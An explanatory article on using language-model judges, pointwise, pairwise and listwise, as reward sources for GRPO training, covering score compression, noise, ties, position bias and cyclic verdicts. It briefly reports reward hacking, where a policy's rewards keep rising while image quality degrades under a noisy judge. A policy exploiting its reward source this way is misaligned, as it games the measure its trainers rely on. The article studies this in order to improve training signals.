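# Pairwise and Pointwise Judges as Reward Sources for Reinforcement Learning

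## How a judge's verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt. A source outside the policy assigns each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so. Over thousands of prompts, the policy drifts toward whatever is rewarded, so the source of the reward is the most important choice in the setup.

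For some tasks, a short program can supply the number by running the policy's code against unit tests, or matching a final answer against a known solution, and returning 1 or 0. This works only where a correct answer exists and the program can recognize it, and programs can miss correct answers over small differences in notation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a study of training on advanced mathematics and physics problems, describes a standard symbolic checker that could not match −4ni with −4in because the two answers wrote the imaginary unit differently. The same study trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on problems whose answers are hard to check this way. Training with a rule-based checker raised the model's average on five mathematics competitions from 35.2 to 35.7 percent. Training with a 32-billion-parameter language model, which had been trained as a grader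 and used the same reference answers, raised it to 43.2 percent.

Tasks such as writing an essay or a research report are non-verifiable, meaning they have no reference answer. For these tasks, the reward usually comes from a judge instead of a program that checks answers. The judge is a second language model that either scores each of the policy's answers alone or picks the better of two.

### What a judge sees and returns

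A pointwise judge reads the prompt and one answer and returns a score, for instance from 1 to 10. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, the judge writes its reasoning before the score. The reasoning helps the judge score more accurately, but the training algorithm receives only the score.

A pairwise judge reads the prompt and two answers and returns the better one, or sometimes a tie. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints one such query, which instructs the judge to identify what the question requires, compare the two responses on requirements such as completeness, factuality and style, and avoid favoring an answer for its position or length. A judge may not be able to follow that last instruction. One of the two responses in this query is always a high-quality reference answer, while other methods pair the policy's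 own answers with each other.

A listwise judge takes three or more answers at once. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built one that takes a principle written in plain language (say, a preference for concise answers without jargon), the prompt and a set of candidate answers. In one call, it returns its reasoning, a score for every answer and a ranking from best to worst.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classifies judges by their output, with pointwise judges giving a score and pairwise judges choosing a winner. Classifying them by input is better, because some pairwise judges return two scores instead of a winner. Those scores are still comparative because the judge reads each answer alongside the other, so a 7 from a pairwise judge doesn't measure the same thing as a 7 from a judge that sees only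 one answer.

Many judges also work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, c_k the k-th criterion, s the judge's score on that criterion and w_k its weight. For a summary of a clinical trial, a rubric might give three points for stating the main result, one for giving the number of patients, and minus two for recommending a treatment the trial did not test. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes just such a scheme of positive and negative weights, scaled so that the reward lies between 0 and 1. The automatic check is then the limiting case, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out: a rubric with one criterion,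 correctness, that a program can test.

Rubrics can be cheap to use. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on 402 prompts, with about seven yes-or-no criteria each, in which the judge cost roughly $12 for 50 steps. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Longer rubrics cost more because judging them in full takes more requests, and Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce that cost in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Liu and colleagues warn that a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a misleading reward, however carefully the judge applies it.

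A rubric can be used with either a pointwise or a pairwise judge. Most rubric rewards are pointwise, because the judge checks each answer against the criteria separately, but a pairwise judge can instead pick the better of two answers on each criterion.

### From rewards to advantages

Most of the training runs at issue here use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. To learn from a reward, an algorithm needs to know whether it was higher or lower than expected. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the policy samples a group of N answers, and the group's own average stands in for the expectation. Each answer i then receives an advantage:

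$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i. Subtracting the mean makes the advantage positive for answers above the group's average and negative for those below it. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards puts every prompt on a common scale, whether the judge scores from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 100. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how much any single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself.

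If the judge becomes more lenient and adds a constant c to every reward in the group, the mean also rises by c, so the numerator (r_i + c) − (mean + c) is still r_i − mean. The standard deviation depends only on distances from the mean, so it doesn't change either, and the advantages stay the same. A group of four poor answers therefore trains the policy the same way as a group of four excellent ones if the gaps between their rewards are equal. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also has no effect because the factor cancels, so the advantages depend only on the relative sizes of the differences within the group.

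A pointwise judge might score four answers to the same prompt, giving A, B and C an 8 and D a 9. A pairwise judge might compare every pair of these answers, six comparisons in all, and rank them consistently from A (worst) to D (best). Each answer's reward is then its win rate, the share of its three comparisons that it won.

| Answer | Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
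|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 8 | −0.58 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| C | 8 | −0.58 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| D | 9 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.34 |

The scores have a mean of 8.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43; the win rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.37. (These figures divide by N inside the standard deviation. Code that divides by N − 1 gives slightly smaller advantages in the same proportions.)

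Training on the scores teaches the policy to write more like D and less like A, B and C, with equal force against each. If C was much better than A, that information is lost, and training pushes C down as much as A. Training on the win rates preserves the difference by pushing A down hard, B down a little, and C up. The standard complaint against pointwise judges is score compression, the crowding of scores into a narrow band, which harms training by hiding differences in quality like the one between A and C.

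Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second problem. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 10 give the same advantages as 8, 8, 8 and 9. The policy takes a full-sized step toward D even if the 9 was a chance fluctuation from an 8.

But the example does not prove that comparing is better, because A, B and C may really have been equally good. If so, the scores were right, and the pairwise judge, which had to pick a winner from each pair, produced a false order that the policy will now learn from. Allowing ties avoids this problem. If the judge rates A, B and C as tied and a tie counts as half a win, each has a win rate of 1/3 and D has a win rate of 1. The advantages are then −0.58 for each of A, B and C and 1.73 for D, identical to those from the scores. The two formats give different advantages only where the pairwise judge reports distinctions that the pointwise judge does not, so which format is better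 depends on whether those distinctions are real.

### Comparisons in, scores out

Comparisons were used as training data long before language models acted as judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to those choices using the Bradley-Terry model, which calculates the probability that one item beats another from the difference in their strengths. The reward model scored behavior without comparing it to anything else, and the learning algorithm received only those scores.

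*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied this method to language models at scale. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and a six-billion-parameter model learned from these pairs to give each answer a single score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents this as the canonical way to build a reward model. Reward models have therefore combined the two formats from the start, since they learn from pairwise comparisons and output pointwise scores.

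Scores that come from comparisons have no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, explains that adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized their rewards to an average of zero, and the InstructGPT team shifted theirs so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. GRPO subtracts the leftover constant for each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* notes that group-relative advantages fit reward models well because these models learn from comparisons.

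Human comparisons were too slow and expensive to collect at every training step, so a model fitted to a sample of them scored the policy's answers instead. A language model can compare those answers during training with a single query, which makes the intermediate scores optional.

### The argument for comparing

The case for taking that option runs as follows.

1. Group-based training needs only the order of the answers within a group.
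2. A judge orders answers better by comparing them than by scoring them one at a time.
3. The extra judge calls that comparing requires are affordable.
4. Therefore comparisons make the better reward.

GRPO uses more than the order of the rewards, because standardizing them cancels shift and scale but preserves the relative size of the gaps. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the third answer an advantage of 0.45, while rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10 put the answers in the same order but give the third one −0.28. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order alone would suffice. It kept a conventional reward model but replaced its scores with evenly spaced ranks, from 2 for the best answer in a group of eight to −2 for the worst, and trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With GPT-5 as the evaluator, the rank-trained policies mostly won between 50 and 60 percent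 of comparisons against GRPO policies at the same stage of training. On summarization and chat, they reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. Some of that speed probably comes from larger updates. Evenly spaced ranks from −2 to 2 have about 1.7 times the variance of standardized scores in a group of eight, so each update tends to be larger, and Choi and colleagues themselves connect this to the faster convergence. The result is decent evidence that discarding the magnitudes does no harm, but weaker evidence that it helps.

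Intuition and some earlier work support the idea that judges rank better by comparing. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. When they replaced the people with error-free synthetic feedback, fitting the reward model to comparisons instead of scores worked much better on the robotics tasks, but neither format was consistently better on Atari. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites that Atari result alongside later gains from pairwise training in mathematical reasoning and speech assessment, and treats the evidence as mixed. All of these results concern what to fit a reward model to, so the reliability of a language model prompted for a verdict still needs to be measured directly in each format.

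Comparing every pair of answers takes six comparisons for a group of four and 28 for a group of eight, and the number grows roughly with the square of the group size. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends partly on how else it could be used, such as scoring every answer several times and taking the average.

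## Telling apart answers of nearly equal quality

Comparing answers takes more judge calls than scoring them, and the extra calls are meant to improve discrimination, the ability to separate answers that really differ in quality. This is different from consistency, which means giving the same verdict when asked the same question again, and from calibration, which means that a judge's scores correspond to something real, such as how often it turns out to be right. A judge that gives every answer an 8 is perfectly consistent but doesn't discriminate at all, so the policy learns nothing from its scores. If a judge instead scores every answer three points too high, but in the right order and with the right gaps, it discriminates perfectly despite its poor calibration, and the inflation cancels out in GRPO. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a reward combines a judge's score with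 a test of whether the answer works, a score that is constant within a group adds no ranking information to the test.

Information retrieval researchers measure a similar property called discriminative power, which is the share of pairs of search systems between which an evaluation method finds a significant difference. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), human relevance labels distinguished 72 percent of the pairs on one standard metric, and labels from GPT-3.5 distinguished 65 percent. A judge used as a reward source must also put the two answers in the right order, because rewarding the worse one harms training.

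### The diagnosis of score compression

Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained agents to plan trips and write research reports. Their paper, *ArenaRL*, argues that pointwise rewards fail for such tasks as the policy improves. The policy's answers to a given prompt become more alike, and the judge scores them all within a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. The judge's scores also contain noise from random sampling of its output and from irrelevant preferences, such as one for length. This noise does not shrink with the band, so it eventually becomes as large as the differences between answers. GRPO then divides by the group's small standard deviation, which turns the noise into full-sized advantages, and training stalls or goes backward. *ArenaRL* proposes ranking the answers in a tournament instead.

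The evidence for this account is thin. The researchers examined the group of answers to one example prompt during training. They measured the spread across the group from a single round of scoring, and the noise by scoring each answer repeatedly. They describe the two as comparable but give no number for either in the text. One group at one moment can't show that the spread narrows as the policy improves, which is the most important part of the argument.

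There is also a catch in the measurement. The spread of observed scores already contains the noise, because independent variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{observed}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{quality}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$$

If the observed spread in a group equaled the noise, none of it would reflect quality, so when the two are "comparable", quality may account for little of the spread. As real differences in quality shrink toward zero, the observed spread falls only to the level of the noise. Dividing by the observed spread therefore never magnifies the noise without limit. The advantages always have a standard deviation of 1, but noise accounts for a growing share of it.

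*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already described the same mechanism in image generation, calling it "illusory advantage". Rewards kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. The paper replaces scores with win rates and lists their larger spread within the group as one benefit. That larger spread comes only from how win rates are calculated, so it doesn't show that the judge can tell the answers apart. If a judge tossed a coin for each of the 28 comparisons in a group of eight, the win rates would still have a standard deviation of about 0.19.

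### How noise gets into the advantages

As answers get closer in quality, noise accounts for more of the variance in their scores. Suppose, for illustration, that scores run from 0 to 1 and each is the answer's real quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The share of the variance that comes from quality is then σ²_quality / (σ²_quality + 0.03²). If quality has a standard deviation of 0.15, that share is 0.0225 / 0.0234, or 96 percent. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the share is 0.0004 / 0.0013, or 31 percent.

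| Spread in real quality | Variance due to quality | Random pair in the right order | Advantage has the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 96% | 94% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 83% | 96% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 75% | 86% |
| 0.02 | 31% | 69% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 60% | 64% |

The third column assumes that quality, too, is normally distributed. The last column uses a formula from *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) for an answer whose quality is one standard deviation from the mean of its group, which here has eight answers. Zheng, Yang and colleagues call the figure optimistic because most answers are closer to the mean and get the wrong sign more often.

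The decline is gradual. Even where noise accounts for 69 percent of the variance, scores put about 69 percent of random pairs in the right order, so training on them should slowly move the policy in the right direction on average. The noise is harmful because of the weight it gets when GRPO divides by the group's observed standard deviation. In the group with a quality spread of 0.15, the observed standard deviation is 0.153, so a chance error of 0.03 becomes an advantage of 0.20. In the group with a spread of 0.02, the same error becomes an advantage of 0.83. GRPO takes equally large steps on both prompts, although the scores are much less reliable for the second.

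One remedy that keeps pointwise scores is to subtract the group's mean score without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a group with nearly equal scores produces a small update. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a conventional reward model. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 48.7 to 52.6 percent, and its creative-writing result on Arena-Hard rose from 61.1 to 68.1. Dropping the division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1, where there was no noise to amplify.

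Dividing by the group's standard deviation isn't always harmful, though. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studied models that recommend items, where the reward was the share of respondents who had named the item. In the worst case, the division gives an item named by one of 40 respondents the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run with a 3-billion-parameter model diverged when using the division. With an added control on length, a 2-billion-parameter model trained normally, and the division helped.

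### What a comparison has to beat

The case for comparing needs more than noisy scores, since a pairwise judge is noisy too. Take two answers whose real quality differs by d, and score each once with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores has a mean of d and, because the two variances add, a standard deviation of σ√2. The scores put the answers in the right order whenever that difference comes out positive, which happens with probability

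$$P(\text{correct order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For answers 0.02 apart and noise of 0.03, this is Φ(0.47), or about 68 percent. That is the break-even point: on such pairs, a comparison helps only if it is right more than 68 percent of the time. For answers 0.05 apart the bar rises to 88 percent, and for answers 0.10 apart to 99 percent, where a comparison has almost nothing left to improve.

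Close pairs are hard for a pairwise judge too, so it won't necessarily beat pointwise scores on them, even though those scores do poorly there. Suppose the pairwise judge estimates the gap d with noise τ and picks the answer that seems better. It is then right with probability Φ(d/τ), which is higher than for the pointwise scores exactly when τ is below σ√2, or 0.042 in this example. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Comparing is more accurate only if the judge estimates the difference between two answers with less noise when it reads them side by side than when it reads them separately.

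A pairwise judge might tell such answers apart better because it sees both at once. Where they contradict each other, it can see the point in dispute, and if it reads the prompt unusually strictly, it marks both answers down equally, so the comparison doesn't change. But it also has twice as much text to keep track of and may favor an answer for its position. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger, since this can't be inferred from score compression.

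The 68 percent figure rests on several assumptions:

- **Independence.** If the judge misreads the prompt the same way every time, the error hits both answers, disappears in the subtraction, and the scores do better than 68 percent.
- **No rounding.** A judge that scores in steps of 0.1 will often give both answers the same number.
- **No bias.** A fixed preference for long answers is not random noise, and a pairwise judge may well have it too.
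- **One score per answer.** Averaging four independent scores halves the noise and raises the bar to 83 percent.

The noise in a real judge's scores can be much larger than 0.03. Zheng and colleagues wrote 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and had three recent models score them from 1 to 10, with randomness set to the minimum. Each judge scored every plan five times unchanged, then scored 55 versions with different wording, order or formatting but the same content. For plans of medium and high quality, the standard deviation across exact repeats was 0.5 to 0.8 points, depending on the number of travelers. Across the reworded versions it was 0.8 to 1.1 points, or roughly 0.09 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plans that must satisfy several people with conflicting wishes are a hard case, so other tasks may produce less noise.

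One of the three judges, Gemini-3-Flash, returned identical scores on every exact repeat, yet on some sets of plans its scores for reworded versions had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Repeated scoring, the method used in *ArenaRL*, would have found no noise in this judge, and averaging the repeats would not reduce the noise from rewording. That noise is the kind that matters in training, because the answers in a GRPO group are all worded differently. Zheng and colleagues tested only pointwise scoring, so it remains unknown whether pairwise comparisons are less affected.

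### Finer scores

Part of the apparent compression is rounding, which is easy to reduce with a finer scale. A yes-or-no verdict can't separate two acceptable answers, however well the judge understands them. Early comparisons of the formats often put pointwise judges at this disadvantage, as *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) showed for search results. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate documents for relevance on scales of 2 to 11 points and measured how well the ratings ordered each query's top ten, with 1 as a perfect result. Averaged over ten public datasets, the measure rose from 0.527 with two points to 0.568 with five and 0.574 with seven, then slipped to 0.571 with eleven. Listwise ranking by the same model reached 0.585, so going from two points to seven closed about four fifths of the gap.

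Across four models and the same ten datasets, listwise ranking beat 11-point scoring by a statistically significant margin in only 9 of 40 combinations. On two private collections of tax documents, ranking's advantage was statistically significant in nearly every combination, though often small. Godfrey and colleagues note that a model could do well in either format if it had memorized a public benchmark, which would hide a real difference. The private data therefore deserve more weight, and based on them, coarse scales seem to explain much of the old gap but not all of it.

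Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ties within GRPO groups in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a rubric. When the judge marked every criterion true or false, between 26 and 38 percent of the answer pairs in a group received identical rewards. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 reduced the ties in all eight settings. Policies trained with these ratings scored higher on seven of eight tests with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but on only three of eight with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. No gain was much above 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

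Oddly, with GPT-OSS-20B, the finer ratings agreed less with reference labels from three stronger models than the true-or-false verdicts did, in all four settings. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the accuracy measure gives partial credit to ratings but not to verdicts. Fewer ties can't fully explain the better training, since random numbers would break ties too. The benefit depends on how often the judge breaks them in favor of the better answer.

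Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this directly. Before a language model writes a score, it computes a probability for every possible score, and trainers usually keep only the most likely one. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a judge gives one answer a 30 percent chance of a 7, 60 percent of an 8 and 10 percent of a 9, and gives another answer 10, 60 and 30 percent. Both get an 8. Averaging over the probabilities instead gives 7.8 and 8.2, which breaks the tie without extra judge calls. The trainer must be able to read the judge's probabilities, which is possible with open-weight models but not with some commercial services.

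The average over a judge's score probabilities was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 tests, which covered four judges and both pointwise and pairwise formats. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the most likely scores on a nine-point scale tied for 17 percent of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 35 percent with Llama-3.1-8B. The probabilities still held information about which tied answer was better, and the better answer had the higher average in 72 percent of GPT-4o's ties and 69 percent of Llama's. The tied pairs account for nearly all of the rise in overall accuracy, from 84.0 to 88.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 percent for Llama.

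Asking for scores from 1 to 99 did not help. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often than before, on 20 percent of pairs, and its accuracy fell to 81.7 percent, presumably because it used a few numbers repeatedly. Averaging helps less when the judge reasons before scoring, because the reasoning leaves most of the probability on one score. On RewardBench, reasoning reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, from 0.103 to 0.039. For Llama, averaging added 7.1 points of accuracy without reasoning and 3.1 with it. Many judges in reinforcement learning reason first, so they would probably see the smaller gain.

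The same experiments compared averaged pointwise scores with pairwise judging. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, using the better of the results with and without reasoning. Each pairwise figure combines two calls, one for each order of the answers.

| Judge | Scored apart, most likely score | Scored apart, averaged | Scored side by side, most likely score | Scored side by side, averaged | Choice of winner, averaged |
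|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 63.9 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 69.7 |

When each judge's most likely score was used, all four judges did better scoring the answers side by side. Using the average score instead reverses that, and makes separate scoring the most accurate method in the table for the three small judges. GPT-4o still does best by choosing a winner. Wang, Zhang and Choi conclude that comparing requires a judge capable enough to use the second answer instead of being distracted by it. Their other benchmark, MT-Bench, supports this less clearly, because pairwise judging was best not only for GPT-4o but also for Mistral and, by about a point, Llama. All four judges date from 2024, and no policy was trained on the averaged scores.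 The pairs in RewardBench are also probably easier to separate than two samples from the same well-trained policy, which differ much less.

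## Consistency across repeats, answer order and sets of answers

A pairwise judge's extra calls are justified only if it orders close answers correctly more often than separate scores do. Testing that requires labels. A weaker test, which needs no labels, is whether a verdict stays the same when nothing about the answers has changed. This kind of consistency takes four forms.

- **Repetition.** A judge that picks A over B should pick A again when it gets the same query a second time.
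- **Order.** A judge that picks A when A comes first should also pick A when B comes first. If it picks whichever answer it reads first, it has position bias.
- **No cycles.** A judge that picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. If it picks C over A, the three verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking fits them all.
- **Agreement between formats.** A judge that scores A higher than B should also pick A when it compares them. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, print a failure: DeepSeek-V3 gave two rewrites of a sentence an 8 and a 6, then called them a tie.

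Pointwise judges can't fail the order or cycle checks, because they score one answer at a time and numbers always form a ranking. None of the four checks measures accuracy, so a judge that always favored the longer answer would pass them all.

### Repeating the same query

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested whether two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, give the same judgment when an identical query is repeated. The 29 tasks covered ten categories, including coding, writing and ethics. Each task had two good answers, A from GPT-4o-mini and B from the larger GPT-4o. The judges compared each pair 50 times, in random order, and could reply A, B or tie. They also scored each answer from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The flip rate is the share of a task's 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one.

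| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Tasks with more than 20% flips | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Tasks where A won most often | 21 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Mean gap between the two answers' average scores | 0.19 | 0.36 |

About one verdict in seven differed from the judge's usual one, but the instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 28 to 46 percent of its verdicts for the three coding tasks and on at most 4 percent for the factual ones. The 56 percent is below the roughly 67 percent that chance would give with three possible verdicts, although Yagubyan describes it as worse than a coin toss.

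Some of this variation comes from random sampling. With the temperature (the setting that controls this randomness) at zero, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Other sources of variation are harder to remove. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges disagreed on 7 of the 29 tasks.

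Majority voting reduces the inconsistency that comes from sampling. A single verdict matched the 50-vote majority 86.6 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for three votes and 95 percent for eleven. On the less stable half of the tasks, it took 15 votes to reach 90 percent. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority, which may be wrong.

In the pairs whose scores barely differed, the two answers' averages were 0.19 or 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, and across all tasks neither answer scored significantly higher. The judges still usually picked a winner. Yagubyan concludes that forcing judges to choose amplifies differences that don't exist.

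The data don't quite support that. The judges weren't forced to choose, because they could declare a tie, though a tie was never GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict on any task. The significance test pooled all the tasks, so it would also find no difference if A were better on some and B on others. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With 50 scores per answer, this noise would produce an average gap of only about 0.1 points between two equally good answers. The observed gaps were two to four times as large, so the judges' own scores probably did reflect small, real preferences.

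Judging roughly from the same figures, with gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 and noise of 0.6, one score per answer would reproduce the order of the 50-score averages only about 59 to 66 percent of the time. One comparison reproduced the majority verdict about 87 percent of the time, so comparisons were more repeatable on these pairs. This repeatability could come from correct judgment or a fixed bias, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The experiment also covers only 29 tasks and two judges from one company. Its pairs were chosen to be close, but that is the relevant case for reinforcement learning, where both answers come from the same policy.

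### Swapping the order

The 21 majorities for A (p = 0.024) are doubtful evidence that GPT-4o-mini favors the answer shown first, which is how Yagubyan interprets them. GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A, so it may have favored its own style, a confound that Yagubyan acknowledges. If each answer kept its label when the order was randomized, position can't explain the result.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured position bias more directly in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare outputs from three models on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, showing each pair in both orders. When the three models were of similar strength, GPT-4-Turbo kept the same preference after a swap in only about 60 percent of comparisons. All three preferences stayed the same on just 217 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo was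 far less consistent, with at least one preference depending on the order for more than 96 percent of instructions. Both judges are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the method works for any judge.

Randomizing the order of the answers is the remedy for position bias that takes the least compute. It stops the bias from favoring any answer on average, but it doesn't make individual verdicts more informative. If a judge always picks the first answer, randomizing the order makes its verdicts random, and GRPO will train on them.

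The alternative is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. The outcome can then depend on how the two results are combined. Suppose a judge gives A a 90 percent chance of being better when A comes first and a 40 percent chance when A comes second. Each answer wins once, so counting verdicts produces a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A 65 percent, so A wins, because the judge was more confident when A came first.

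Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested this, using Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that reasoned first and could declare ties. Merging the final verdicts from two calls gave 56.7 percent accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities from the same calls before choosing a verdict gave 73.1 percent. Averaging again requires access to the judge's probabilities. Without them, the simplest approach is to add up the votes, as *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) does for candidate translations. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, over both orders of every pair.

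Judging both orders can't create a preference that the judge doesn't have. For GPT-4-Turbo, Xu and colleagues found that it reduced inconsistent sets of three verdicts by 17 to 44 percent compared with random ordering, with the smallest reduction when the compared models were most alike. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it slightly increased inconsistent sets, because the judge's opposite preferences in the two orders canceled out and left many near-ties. Near-ties are arguably the right output for a judge that can't tell the answers apart, but the policy learns nothing from them.

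Asking the judge to reason first isn't a reliable fix either. In Xu and colleagues' closest-matched set, reasoning increased the number of instructions for which all three verdicts stayed the same when the answer order was swapped, from 217 to 301. But it also increased the number with inconsistent sets of verdicts, from 23 to 47. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning made severe position bias more common with their judges.

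### How often judges go in circles

*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that when every pair of answers has a winner, any cycle of more than three answers contains three that form a cycle themselves. Checking every set of three answers is therefore enough to tell whether a ranking fits all the verdicts.

Four groups have measured how often judges fail this check, but they count different things. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, mainly studied how irrelevant features sway judges, but an appendix reports failures for two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several answers each. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, tested newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on sets of four answers. Xu and colleagues' figures below are for GPT-4-Turbo judging the most closely matched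 models in their study. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, among others, on sets of four and five answers.

| Judge | Answers in a set | Do inconsistencies involving ties count? | Sets with an inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | yes | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | yes | 7.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | no | 2.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | yes | 8.4% |
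| GPT-5.2 | 4 | no | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | no | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4 | yes | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | yes | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | yes | 24.3% |

The rows can't be used to rank the judges, because larger sets offer more chances for a cycle and counting ties adds many cases. A rate of 5 percent is low compared with chance. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25 percent of sets of three and 62.5 percent of sets of four.

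It would be a mistake to read it as a 5 percent error rate, however. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each verdict is wrong independently with probability e. A cycle appears if only the verdict on A and C is wrong, or if only that verdict is right:

$$P(\text{cycle}) = e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

When e is 10 percent, 27 percent of sets contain at least one wrong verdict, but only 9 percent contain a cycle. The other two thirds of the faulty sets still form a consistent ranking, because swapping two neighbors in a ranking gives another ranking. With real judges, an even larger share of errors probably goes undetected this way, because most cycles come from a wrong verdict on A and C, the pair furthest apart and so the easiest to get right.

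Cycles become more common as answers get closer in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's rate of strict cycles (those without ties) was 0.25 percent when the three models differed clearly in strength and 2.9 percent when they were similar. Position bias accounts for most of them. Of the 23 cycles among similar models, 22 occurred on instructions where at least one preference had changed with the answer order. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges also have inherently circular preferences, but the one remaining case in 217 is weak evidence for that.

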